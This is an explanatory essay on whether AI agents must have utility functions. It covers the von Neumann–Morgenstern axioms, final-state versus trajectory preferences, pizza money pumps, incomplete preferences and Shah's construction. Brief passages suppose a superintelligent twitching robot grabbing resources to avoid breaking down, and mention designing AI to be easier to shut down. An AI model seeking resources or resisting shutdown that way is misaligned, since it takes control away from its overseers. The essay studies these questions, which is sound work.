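# Preferences over future world states and preferences over trajectories: what it presupposes to say that an AI agent has a utility function

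## What does it mean to say that an agent has a utility function?

A utility function assigns a number to each thing that might happen, with higher numbers for things the agent prefers. An "agent" here is anything that chooses among options, such as a person or a chess program. Economists use utility functions to model shoppers and investors, and AI researchers use them to describe the results a machine steers toward.

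In AI safety, people often argue that advanced AI would be dangerous because it would maximise a utility function. Shah (2018) sets out this argument in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* before criticising it. The argument is that a system far smarter than people would make no consistency errors that people could spot, since it could spot them too. People should therefore model it as maximising expected utility, and many agree that expected utility maximisers are dangerous. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what the utility function ranks. The mathematics allows it to rank either the states the world could end up in or whole courses of events, including the agent's own actions.

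### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from comparisons alone. They began with a set of outcomes, which can be whatever the agent ranks, and with lotteries over those outcomes. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, such as a 40% chance of a banana and a 60% chance of a new car. A banana for certain is also a lottery, with probability 1 on the banana. The notation L ≽ M means that the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M.

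The theorem rests on four axioms about these comparisons. The first is completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, even if it finds them equally good. A sensible person might not satisfy this axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who has no ranking between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Transitivity means that if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N. Continuity means that if M ranks between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M, so tiny changes in probability never abruptly flip a preference. An outcome of infinite value, like the eternal life in Pascal's wager, would violate continuity. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change the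 preference between them. For example, someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok must also prefer a coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that L ≽ M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M. For a lottery that yields outcomes x₁, …, xₖ with probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, the expected utility is

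EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₖu(xₖ).

The proof constructs the utility function from the agent's preferences alone. It assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By continuity, for every outcome in between there is some probability p such that the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is p. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, so Bangkok's utility is 3/4. Independence then lets us replace each prize in a complicated lottery with its equivalent gamble between best and worst. For example, a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam becomes a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. Every lottery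 reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise. That chance equals the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers lotteries where it is higher.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam were assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would get 4 and the person would make the same choices. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in their unit and zero point. A utility of 12 therefore means nothing on its own, and we can't tell which of two agents stands to gain more by comparing their utility functions.

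The relative sizes of the gaps between an agent's utilities affect what it chooses under risk. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If the walker assigns utility 10 to staying dry without an umbrella, 5 to staying dry with one and 0 to getting wet, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the walker still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

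### What a representation leaves open

Mathematicians call results of this kind representation theorems. They show that if an agent's comparisons obey the axioms, some function reproduces those comparisons. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI Safety* that such a preference relation "behaves as if" it were maximising expected utility. The theorems do not establish whether the agent stores a utility number anywhere, or what drives its choices.

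*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017), an essay defending expected utility as a standard for good decisions, uses the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as his budget allows. Suppose Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuses every option that costs more than $600,000, with no options in between. His spending fits a price of $510,000 per life and a price of $590,000 equally well, and he may never have let himself think of a price.

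Some philosophers think utility measures something real, such as strength of desire. Others, along with many economists, treat it as a convenient way of writing preferences down. Jean Hampton, Lyle Zynda, and Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg have all objected to inferring what an agent is like from how it can be represented. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection, an agent that can be described as maximising expected utility can also be described as failing to maximise it and having degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability. Anyone who prefers the first description needs some further reason.

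"Preference" is also ambiguous. On the revealed-preference view, popular among economists, to prefer A to B is to be disposed to choose A over B. Preferences are then automatically complete, because the agent has to choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and an agent may have no such judgement about some pairs of options.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies representation theorems to AI models. A footnote explains that "representation" is meant only in the sense used in these theorems, and does not refer to the feature representations that machine-learning researchers discuss. The paper raises the possibility of training a model only to reduce its violations of the axioms. Nobody would have to specify an objective; once the violations were gone, the theorem would guarantee that some objective rationalises the model's behaviour.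 The developer would then know that such an objective exists, but might not know which one it is.

### What counts as an outcome

The only fact about outcomes that the proof uses is that the agent ranks lotteries over them, and writers have taken outcomes to be very different things. Textbook examples of outcomes include a million dollars and death. Yudkowsky describes the utility function as something that "takes in a fruit and spits out a utility". Wikipedia's *Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem* (2010) had the function range over outcomes "at some specified point in the future", which ties utility to a date without any justification from the axioms. Levine gives the set of all trajectories, or complete records of what happens, as an example of a set of outcomes. Most decision theorists today are at least as permissive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they count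 among the consequences any fact about the decision-maker's situation that matters to her.

For AI, Shah singles out two kinds of outcome, a world state (a snapshot of the world at one time) and a whole universe-history. The theorem holds for both. Shah finds it rather uninteresting for histories and potentially more interesting for snapshots. But he adds that snapshots cannot capture everything people care about, and he sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility function would be defined over them.

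### States, trajectories and rewards

The vocabulary for stating this exactly comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) distinguish the agent, which selects actions, from the environment, which is everything outside the agent and responds with new situations and rewards. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* presents the usual model of this interaction.

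A Markov decision process, or MDP, has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for that move. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state of an MDP changes with what the agent does, whereas decision theorists use "state" for things outside the agent's control, such as whether it rains.

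A trajectory, or history, is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish:

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, sₙ).

Leaving out the actions gives only a sequence of states. A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation it could meet, including those it never reaches. The rule can depend on the current state alone, but Levine allows it to depend on the agent's whole past and to select actions at random.

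Given a policy and a starting state, the MDP assigns a probability to every trajectory. A policy is therefore a lottery, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, over trajectories and also over final states sₙ. An expected-utility maximiser could rank policies by the average of a history utility u(τ), which may depend on anything in the trajectory, or by the average of a final-state utility u(sₙ), which depends only on the final state.

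Reinforcement learning adds a further kind of number. Reward is what arrives at a single step, rₜ₊₁ = R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones:

G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ.

In the textbook chapter *Reinforcement learning*, a penguin receives a reward of 1 for landing on a fish, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, so a fish on its third move adds only 0.81 to the return. The value function Vπ(s) is the expected return for an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2025) treats continuing tasks, which have no last step, separately from tasks with a finite horizon. The returns of continuing tasks are still finite if γ is below 1 and the rewards are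 bounded, but these tasks have no final state for a utility function to rank.

Designers use a reward function to score an agent during training, but Levine warns that the trained agent often does not adopt it as its own utility function.

### The diner and the pizzas

A small MDP, adapted from an example of Yudkowsky's, can distinguish these inputs. A diner has an onion, pineapple or mushroom pizza and some cents. Each state is a pair of pizza and cents, and the diner starts at (mushroom, 3). At each of three steps, the diner may keep the pizza, pay one cent to swap it for either of the other kinds, or leave one cent as a tip. With no cents left, the diner can only keep the pizza. In Yudkowsky's original, only one of the swaps costs a cent.

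For a final-state utility, let onion be worth 10, pineapple 5 and mushroom 0, and add the cents left over:

U(s₃) = worth of the pizza in s₃ + cents in s₃.

The history utility comes from Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, who imagines a customer with no interest in pizza at all, whose joy lies in making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen:

H(τ) = number of swaps among a₀, a₁ and a₂.

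The reward function suits a diner who enjoys whatever pizza is on the table at each step and minds each cent as it goes:

R(s, a, s′) = worth of the pizza in s′ − cents given up in the move.

Four ways of spending the evening, with γ = 0.9 for the return, come out as follows.

| What the diner does | Final state | Final-state utility U | History utility H | Return G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap for onion, keep, keep | (onion, 2) | 12 | 1 | 26.1 |
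| Keep, keep, swap for onion | (onion, 2) | 12 | 1 | 7.29 |
| Swap for pineapple, then onion, then mushroom | (mushroom, 0) | 0 | 3 | 11.29 |
| Tip, tip, tip | (mushroom, 0) | 0 | 0 | −2.71 |

U gives the onion pizza the same value whether it comes early or late, while the return falls by almost three quarters if the diner waits. Three swaps leave the same pizza and the same empty purse as three tips, so U assigns them the same value, but H ranks three swaps highest in the table and three tips lowest. The game includes the tip because without it, the number of missing cents would show how often the waiter had run, and a final-state utility that favoured an empty purse could imitate H. The return also assigns a number to a whole trajectory, so it is a history utility of a special form, one that adds up step by step.

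The same functions work when outcomes are uncertain. If the kitchen sent pineapple instead of onion one time in ten, asking for onion on the last step would be a lottery with an expected U of 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 7 = 11.5. A policy for this world might be "swap for onion if the pizza is anything else and a cent remains; otherwise keep". It covers the state (pineapple, 1), which this diner never reaches with a reliable kitchen. The policy's value at (mushroom, 3) is 26.1 with three steps to go and 9 with one.

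### Two senses of "consequentialist"

Byrnes calls an agent consequentialist if it decides based on preferences about the state of the world after a course of action is over or, more typically, long after. A diner with utility U fits this definition, but the diner who likes to see the waiter run does not. In moral philosophy, consequentialism is a family of theories according to which the rightness of an act depends on how good its consequences are. A machine that ranked futures purely by how many paperclips they ended up containing would be consequentialist in Byrnes's sense without holding any moral theory. Utilitarians, the best-known moral consequentialists, usually count well-being at every moment, and that total can't be worked out from the final state alone. Yudkowsky likewise warns that utilitarianism is a separate philosophy, and that an agent can have a utility function without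 valuing all lives equally.

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected to his usage, arguing that preferences over trajectories are still preferences over consequences in the physical world, and if anything the purest form of consequentialism. This is fair as a point about the ordinary meaning of "consequence". But if "consequentialism" covers every ranking of trajectories, every agent with a utility function is a consequentialist and the label doesn't distinguish between them. That is a good reason to reserve it for preferences purely about future states.

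If someone predicts that an advanced AI will have a utility function, they might mean one like U. In that case, a diner who pays three cents to go round in a circle has made a mistake, and an AI that never makes such mistakes can behave only in certain ways. They might instead mean one like H, but Shah claims that every possible behaviour maximises some function of that sort, and if he is right, the prediction rules out no behaviour. They might also mean a reward function, though the AI may not have adopted the one used in its training. Anyone making the prediction therefore needs to say which input the function takes and why they expect an AI to have a utility function of that kind.

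## Why does the money-pump argument need preferences about how things end up?

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent worse off by its own ranking. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that preferences should be consistent, because someone with inconsistent preferences could end up paying for nothing. In AI safety, the usual reference for this argument is Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*.

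### The pizza loop

Suppose a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utility function over pizzas fits these tastes, since it would need u(onion) > u(pineapple) > u(mushroom) > u(onion). Yudkowsky asks why that should bother anyone who isn't already attached to the mathematics. He answers with a series of trades, in which the diner starts with a mushroom pizza and three cents and pays one cent for each swap.

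| Swap | Pizza afterwards | Cents left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | mushroom | 3 |
| Mushroom for pineapple | pineapple | 2 |
| Pineapple for onion | onion | 1 |
| Onion for mushroom | mushroom | 0 |

After three swaps, the diner has the same kind of pizza as at the start and is three cents poorer. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does strictly better. The diner could have kept the mushroom pizza and the money.

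The argument makes several assumptions about the diner. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, from the online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay, defines preferring one topping to another as choosing the first when offered both. The diner must also care enough about each swap to pay a cent for it. For readers who doubt that anyone would, Yudkowsky suggests imagining a stronger preference, such as not wanting your house to burn down. Finally, the preferences must stay the same all evening, because a diner who changes their mind between swaps hasn't contradicted themselves.

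The pump also requires the diner to decide on each offer without considering later ones. If they knew all three offers in advance, they would realise that accepting the onion pizza leads to swapping it for mushroom, so they would keep the pineapple pizza and their remaining two cents. More elaborate pumps, such as those in Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), are meant to work even on agents who know every trade in advance.

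Finally, the argument requires the diner to prefer having more money. Yudkowsky admits this in a footnote, and adds that anyone who doesn't care who holds the penny can instead consider the time wasted moving pizza around.

To see where "worse off" comes in, we can write the diner's choices as preferences between pairs of pizza and cents:

(pineapple, 2) ≻ (mushroom, 3)
(onion, 1) ≻ (pineapple, 2)
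(mushroom, 0) ≻ (onion, 1)

Here ≻ means "is strictly preferred to". None of these swaps is a loss, since the diner likes each pair better than the one before. The loss appears only when we add a fourth preference:

(mushroom, 3) ≻ (mushroom, 0).

The money-pump argument compares the end of an evening spent keeping the pizza with the end of an evening spent swapping it. It assumes that more cents are better, and that the two evenings are otherwise equally good because they end with the same pizza. The second assumption gives no weight to anything that happened along the way, so the argument ranks trajectories by a final-state utility, u(τ) = U(s₃).

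If we grant all this, the diner has made a mistake, but the argument doesn't show which topping they should like best. Any of the six strict orderings of the three toppings would avoid the loop.

### The diner who enjoys the waiter's trips

Byrnes's customer in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, who only wants to see the waiter run, behaves in the same way and pays a cent for each trip. Let each trip be worth 2 to the customer and each cent be worth 1:

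W(τ) = 2 × (trips to the kitchen) − (cents spent).

The loop scores 2 × 3 − 3 = +3. Keeping the mushroom pizza scores 0, and swapping once for pineapple and then stopping scores +1, so talking the customer out of the last two swaps would leave them worse off. No step can add more than 1 to the total, so completing the loop is the best this customer can do in three steps.

An observer would see the same pizzas and the same payments in both cases. The first diner has wasted three cents and the second has spent them well only because we changed our assumption about what the diner ranks.

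Byrnes says that Yudkowsky "sneaks in" the assumption that the person cares about which pizza they end up eating. That is a little harsh, since Yudkowsky's speaker states their tastes in pizza at the start. But Yudkowsky doesn't point out that the argument would fail without those tastes. This matters for AI because, when we watch an unfamiliar machine go round in a circle, we may have no statement of its preferences to rely on.

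The loop can also make sense to someone who does care about pizza. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) describes an agent that pays a penny each time to trade an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. Perhaps the agent values a banana more than an apple at time 1, a carrot more than a banana at time 2, and an apple more than a carrot at time 3. Our diner might likewise want pineapple first, onion second and mushroom last, and think three cents a fair price for the variety. Shah's construction applies this kind of reinterpretation to every possible behaviour.

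One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the state of the world contains records of the past, so a preference about histories can also be a preference about a future state. Suppose the restaurant keeps a log of the waiter's trips, and the customer wants the log to show as many trips as possible at closing time. This is a preference about how things end up, and the customer might satisfy it by ordering the same three swaps.

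Byrnes's reply depends on whether the customer can tamper with the log. If so, the customer will write extra trips into the log instead of making the waiter take them, as we'd expect from someone who cared only about the final state. If nobody can tamper with the log, Byrnes thinks it more helpful to say that the customer has preferences over histories, and that the log is just a way of implementing them.

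### Lives, fruit and gambles

Yudkowsky is more explicit about what the agent wants in his example of Robert, a hospital administrator. Robert has $100 million to spend and a list of options. A new dialysis machine costs $100,000 and will save three lives. A liver transplant for a five-year-old costs $1 million and will save one. Training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and will save a hundred lives on average. Yudkowsky stipulates that Robert wants to save as many lives as possible, counts every life equally and doesn't care about money. Robert therefore ranks outcomes by the number of lives saved, and money matters only because it limits what he can buy.

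If Robert pays for the transplant and refuses the dialysis machine, he has made a mistake by his own standards. Buying the machine instead would save two more people and leave him $900,000 to spend on others. Yudkowsky claims more generally that unless Robert's choices fit some consistent price per life, he could save more people by spending the same money differently. Yudkowsky allows for exceptions when an option costs more than what is left of the budget.

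The story comes from an experiment published in 2000, in which most subjects were angry at Robert for even considering the question. Some people might think a hospital should never weigh a sick child against equipment. An administrator who agreed with them might pay for Johnny's transplant, save fewer people overall, and still do well by his own ranking, because the ranking covers how he treats patients as well as how many survive. I think he would be open to serious moral criticism, but he wouldn't be inconsistent. Yudkowsky accepts that logic alone can't prove Robert must want to save as many lives as possible.

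A later example needs a weaker assumption. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than she started with. We can tell that this is worse without knowing how she values apples against oranges, provided she prefers more apples to fewer. But if she enjoys haggling, she might reasonably give up three apples for a morning at the market.

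Yudkowsky then turns to gambles, using a version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9u($5m). The second requires 0.45u($5m) > 0.5u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9u($5m) > u($1m). No utility function over amounts of money can satisfy both inequalities.

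To turn this into a pump, Yudkowsky imagines a switch with two settings. Setting A pays $1 million for certain and setting B gives a 90% chance of $5 million, but a coin toss first decides whether the person gets to play. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, the person is choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so they pay a cent to move the switch to B. If they win the toss, A now offers a certain $1 million, so they pay another cent to move the switch back to A, which leaves them two cents poorer with the switch where it started.

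A person caught in this way might say they value the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky agrees that such feelings can be worth something, though he thinks they fall outside the expected utility formalism. He adds that it would be unwise to care more about a minute's emotion than about millions of dollars or human lives. That may be good advice about what to value, but someone who ranks whole histories could still count the minute of relief as part of what their two cents bought.

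### Preferences with gaps

These arguments also assume completeness, the axiom that the agent can compare any two options. Yudkowsky calls his examples intuitive arguments rather than proofs, and names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility. Wald's theorem, which concerns dominated strategies, also assumes complete preferences.

An agent with incomplete preferences has at least one pair of options where it doesn't prefer either and doesn't find them equally good. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell give the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of the others. We can't treat the missing preferences as ties, because then mushroom and pepperoni would each have the same utility as anchovy, and so the same utility as each other, even though the person prefers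 pepperoni.

A small bonus can help tell a gap from a tie. If someone finds anchovy and pepperoni exactly equal, adding a cent to the anchovy will make them choose it. If they have a gap between the two, the cent may make no difference.

There is a pump for this diner too. They start with pepperoni, accept a swap for anchovy, and then accept a swap from anchovy to mushroom, because they have no preference between the two toppings in either swap. They end up with mushroom, although they prefer pepperoni and could have kept it. This again counts as a loss because we are comparing two end states. Unlike the diner in the pizza loop, this diner had no preference that compelled them to accept either swap.

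The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent can use this freedom to avoid dominated strategies by never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up pepperoni, the diner refuses mushroom and keeps the anchovy. This doesn't go against their preferences, since they never preferred mushroom to anchovy.

Thornley also argues that the policy will never force an agent to act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences and can foresee the coming trades. Suppose the agent turns down A and later has to choose between B and C. The policy could make the agent choose against its preferences only by forbidding B, for being worse than A, when the agent strictly prefers B to C. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A. An agent with foresight would have taken A, because both remaining options are worse.

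If Thornley is right, an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid every dominated strategy without maximising expected utility, since no utility function represents such preferences. People in AI safety often cite theorems said to show that any agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing a dominated strategy. Thornley concludes that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't show this, because it takes completeness as an axiom and isn't about losses.

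Wentworth and Lorell reply that agents with gaps would have a reason to fill them. The diner can be pictured as a committee of two, in which either member can veto a swap. From best to worst, one member ranks the pizzas pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and the other ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. They agree that pepperoni beats mushroom but disagree about where anchovy belongs, so the committee has the gaps described above. Suppose they have a mushroom pizza, and the kitchen will offer to swap it for anchovy, and then the anchovy for pepperoni. The first member vetoes the anchovy, so they are stuck with mushroom, although both would rather have pepperoni. They would do better to agree in advance to allow both swaps. They would then act like someone who ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

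Thornley answers that *Why Not Subagents?* considers only a short-sighted veto rule. He agrees that agents who follow this rule will choose dominated strategies, but agents could follow a different rule. A diner who looked ahead could accept the anchovy to get the pepperoni, without settling how much they like anchovy.

Passing up a sure gain is different from accepting a sure loss, and people disagree about whether capable systems would avoid both. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker argues that competition stops anyone from pumping resources out of the systems that control them, but gives those systems no similar reason to avoid preferences that depend on the path they have taken. The other speaker replies that the systems would avoid such preferences to avoid passing up free gains.

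Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* sets out formal conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid both problems. The agent uses a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality to evaluate whole plans instead of judging one trade at a time. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) had already proposed a choice rule called Strong Maximality and denied that rationality requires complete preferences.

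One objection to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* is that the agent still fills in the gaps in its preferences, only at the very beginning instead of gradually. This is partly right, since once our diner has picked a plan for the evening, they may behave just like someone with a complete ranking. But suppose that over many evenings they sometimes choose anchovy and sometimes pepperoni, whether or not we add a cent to the anchovy. No utility function over the final pizza and cents would fit that pattern, because the extra cent would break any tie.

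How an agent with gaps should choose is less clear when it doesn't know what it will get. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the anchovy pizza and which holds the pepperoni, and someone then adds a cent to the left-hand box. The left-hand box seems better, since it offers the same chance of each pizza, plus a cent. But however the coin landed, the choice is between one pizza and a different pizza with a cent, and the diner may have no preference between those. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Tomi Francis and Johan Gustafsson argue that the diner should prefer the left-hand box. Others think either choice is permissible.

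People seem to have gaps in their preferences. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports an experiment designed to separate choices that some complete ranking could explain from choices that none could. When subjects violated expected utility theory, even flexible models with complete preferences often failed to explain their choices. This is evidence that agents don't automatically have complete preferences, though it doesn't tell us whether training would remove the gaps from an AI's preferences. Some researchers hope to leave such gaps in deliberately, to make an AI easier to shut down.

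Bales is less convinced by Thornley's objection. He suspects that the pump against incomplete preferences works if we only want to model how an AI behaves, and he thinks Thornley is asking a different question, about how the AI makes decisions. But he mentions this only in a footnote and doesn't defend it in detail.

### Would an advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Bales mainly criticises the argument that uses money pumps to make predictions about AI systems at least as capable as people. Bales rejects all three claims the argument needs: that an agent can be exploited if it violates any of the four axioms, that advanced AI won't be exploitable, and that knowing an AI maximises expected utility would help us predict what it does.

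Bales rejects the first because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest thing is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, whether the risk is 10%, 0.01%, or smaller still. Such an agent isn't guaranteed to lose anything it values, though its behavior might seem excessive. Bales points out that an AI could behave this way if it assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people.

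The claim that advanced AI won't be exploitable rests on the assumptions that developers will work hard to make AI competent and that being exploitable is a form of incompetence. Bales replies that successful organisations are often exploitable in principle. On a company board, for example, Alice might rank three plans Z, X, Y from best to worst, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the board has cyclic preferences, like the diner in the pizza loop. Yet plenty of companies make decisions by majority vote and do fine.

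This is partly because money pumps are hard to carry out. Someone has to know about the inconsistency, want to take advantage of it, and have the right things to trade. Anyone who could do all that could probably find another way to exploit the agent, since fraud and threats also work on people with perfectly consistent preferences. Checking every decision for consistency against a detailed model of the world would also take too much computation, and developers might benefit more from teaching an AI about, say, the stock market than from removing its last few inconsistencies.

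Bales does accept the weaker claim that pressure to be competent will probably make AI systems less exploitable than they would otherwise be, especially in situations that they often encounter or where someone is likely to take advantage of them. This seems right to me, but whether a behaviour counts as exploitation still depends on what the system wants. Training might remove the habit of paying to go in circles from a system that wants pizza and money, but the same habit would help a system that wanted to see the waiter run get what it wants.

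For this reason, Bales thinks the claim about prediction fails most completely. We can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility if we are free to choose the utility function, so the description is useful only if we already have some idea of which functions are plausible. We might get that idea by studying current training methods, or by arguing that successful agents tend to have fairly simple utility functions. But the money-pump argument was appealing because it seemed to let us predict how AI would behave from very little information. Bales suggests that if we first have to find out what sort of thing an AI will care about, that knowledge may be more informative than the expected utility model.

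## Does a utility function over whole histories rule out any behaviour?

Bales objected that we can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility if we may choose the utility function freely. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah shows how to find such a function for any policy, using only the policy itself.

### Shah's construction

Suppose we know what an agent would do after every possible history h. Define

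U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The utility of a whole history is the sum of this number over all its steps. In a task with n steps, no history can have a utility above n, because no step yields more than 1. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, whatever the world does, so its total is always n and the policy is optimal. An agent that has any chance of departing from the policy has an expected total below n.

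The proof doesn't depend on what the actions achieve. For example, leaving all three cents as tips came bottom or joint bottom on every function in the pizza table. If the diner's policy is "always tip", that evening is worth 3 under U, while swapping for an onion pizza and keeping it is worth 0. An unreliable kitchen makes no difference, because U depends only on what the diner does, not on which pizza arrives.

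Shah's best-known example is a robot that constantly twitches. Its utility function U(h, a) is 1 whenever the action a is a twitch, so the robot maximises its utility. He adds an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A", and one that follows a table listing a randomly generated action for every history. Shah sees no particular way to exploit any of them. The robot doesn't seem to have preferences in the ordinary sense, so it's hard to say what would count as a loss for it.

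Shah points out that *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a plan for training AI systems on people's feedback, had already used this idea to argue that a good reward function must exist. The function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to the set of all histories in which it does what its users want. An agent that maximises this reward will stay inside the set. The paper warns that in practice a learned reward model might be too small to represent such a function, or might need too much feedback to learn it.

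### Policies that end the episode

One of those authors commented on Shah's essay that the construction can fail when an agent's actions affect how long it keeps running. Suppose the robot's battery will die after the next step unless the robot plugs itself in. If it twitches, it gets 1 and the episode ends. If it plugs itself in, it gets 0 but can then twitch for five more steps, for a total of 5. So a robot that only twitches does not maximise U.

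The fix is to award 0 at every step from the first deviation onward, so a step scores 1 only if the agent has followed the policy at every step so far. Plugging in then scores 0, and twitching still scores 1. The general proof compares the policy with any alternative that departs from it at some point. Their scores are equal up to that point because they have behaved alike. From then on the alternative scores nothing, while the policy scores at least 1 for its next action. Shah accepted the correction and explained that he had been assuming episodes that never end.

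*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) avoids the problem by using penalties. The reward is 0 for any action a given policy might take and −1 for any other action. No total can exceed 0, and the policy always gets exactly 0, however long the episode lasts. If the policy involves no chance, it is the only optimal one. The proof also covers policies that involve chance, but other policies can then be optimal too. If a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to twitch left or right, both twitches earn 0, so a robot that always twitches left does just as well.

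The two versions of Shah's function also describe different robots. Another commenter worried that a twitching robot might try to gain control of resources, since it can't twitch if it breaks down. Shah agreed that a superintelligent robot trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat. The original function, which adds up twitches, fits that robot. But Shah had in mind something like a random number generator wired to a set of motors, which would do nothing to protect itself. The repaired function fits this harmless robot better, because it gives no credit for twitches that the robot made possible by doing something else first.

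### What follows from the construction

Every behaviour maximises some utility function, and some behaviour, like the robot's twitching, isn't aimed at anything. So the fact that an AI maximises some utility function doesn't show that it pursues goals. Shah uses "goal-directed" intuitively, without formally defining it, but one clear case of behaviour without a goal is enough for the argument.

Shah argues that even an intelligent system need not pursue goals, because it could contain an accurate model of the world, including how to change it, without that model affecting its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but then the reason to expect goals comes from what people build rather than from the theorem. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI. He also expects that an AI that explicitly stores a utility function would pursue goals most of the time, because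 a function has to be fairly simple to be stored, and simple functions tend to produce goal-directed behaviour. Yudkowsky's 2026 reply to Shah, that training would remove a preference for going in circles, is also an argument about how people make AI systems.

The construction also weakens another common argument, that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function would bring about a catastrophe. Suppose a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and someone mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which a person stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the worst result is a stubbed toe. Shah thinks the worry applies to functions that get a broad concept wrong, such as whether people care about their experiences reflecting reality. But he considers those a special group of functions, all of which lead to goal-directed behaviour.

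### What the axioms still demand

In a world without chance, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require little more than a transitive ranking of histories. An observer who sees an agent bring about one history can always rank that history first.

The axioms demand more when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a robot can press a left or a right button, and four histories are possible. In A and C the robot presses left, and in B and D it presses right. It makes these choices, none of which is a tie:

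- When left leads to A and right leads to B, it presses left.
- When left leads to C and right leads to D, it presses left.
- When a fair coin decides which of those two situations it is in, it presses right.

The first two choices require u(A) > u(B) and u(C) > u(D), so ½u(A) + ½u(C) must exceed ½u(B) + ½u(D). The third choice requires the opposite. No utility function over the four histories fits all three choices, and the robot has violated independence. So even preferences over whole histories can be inconsistent.

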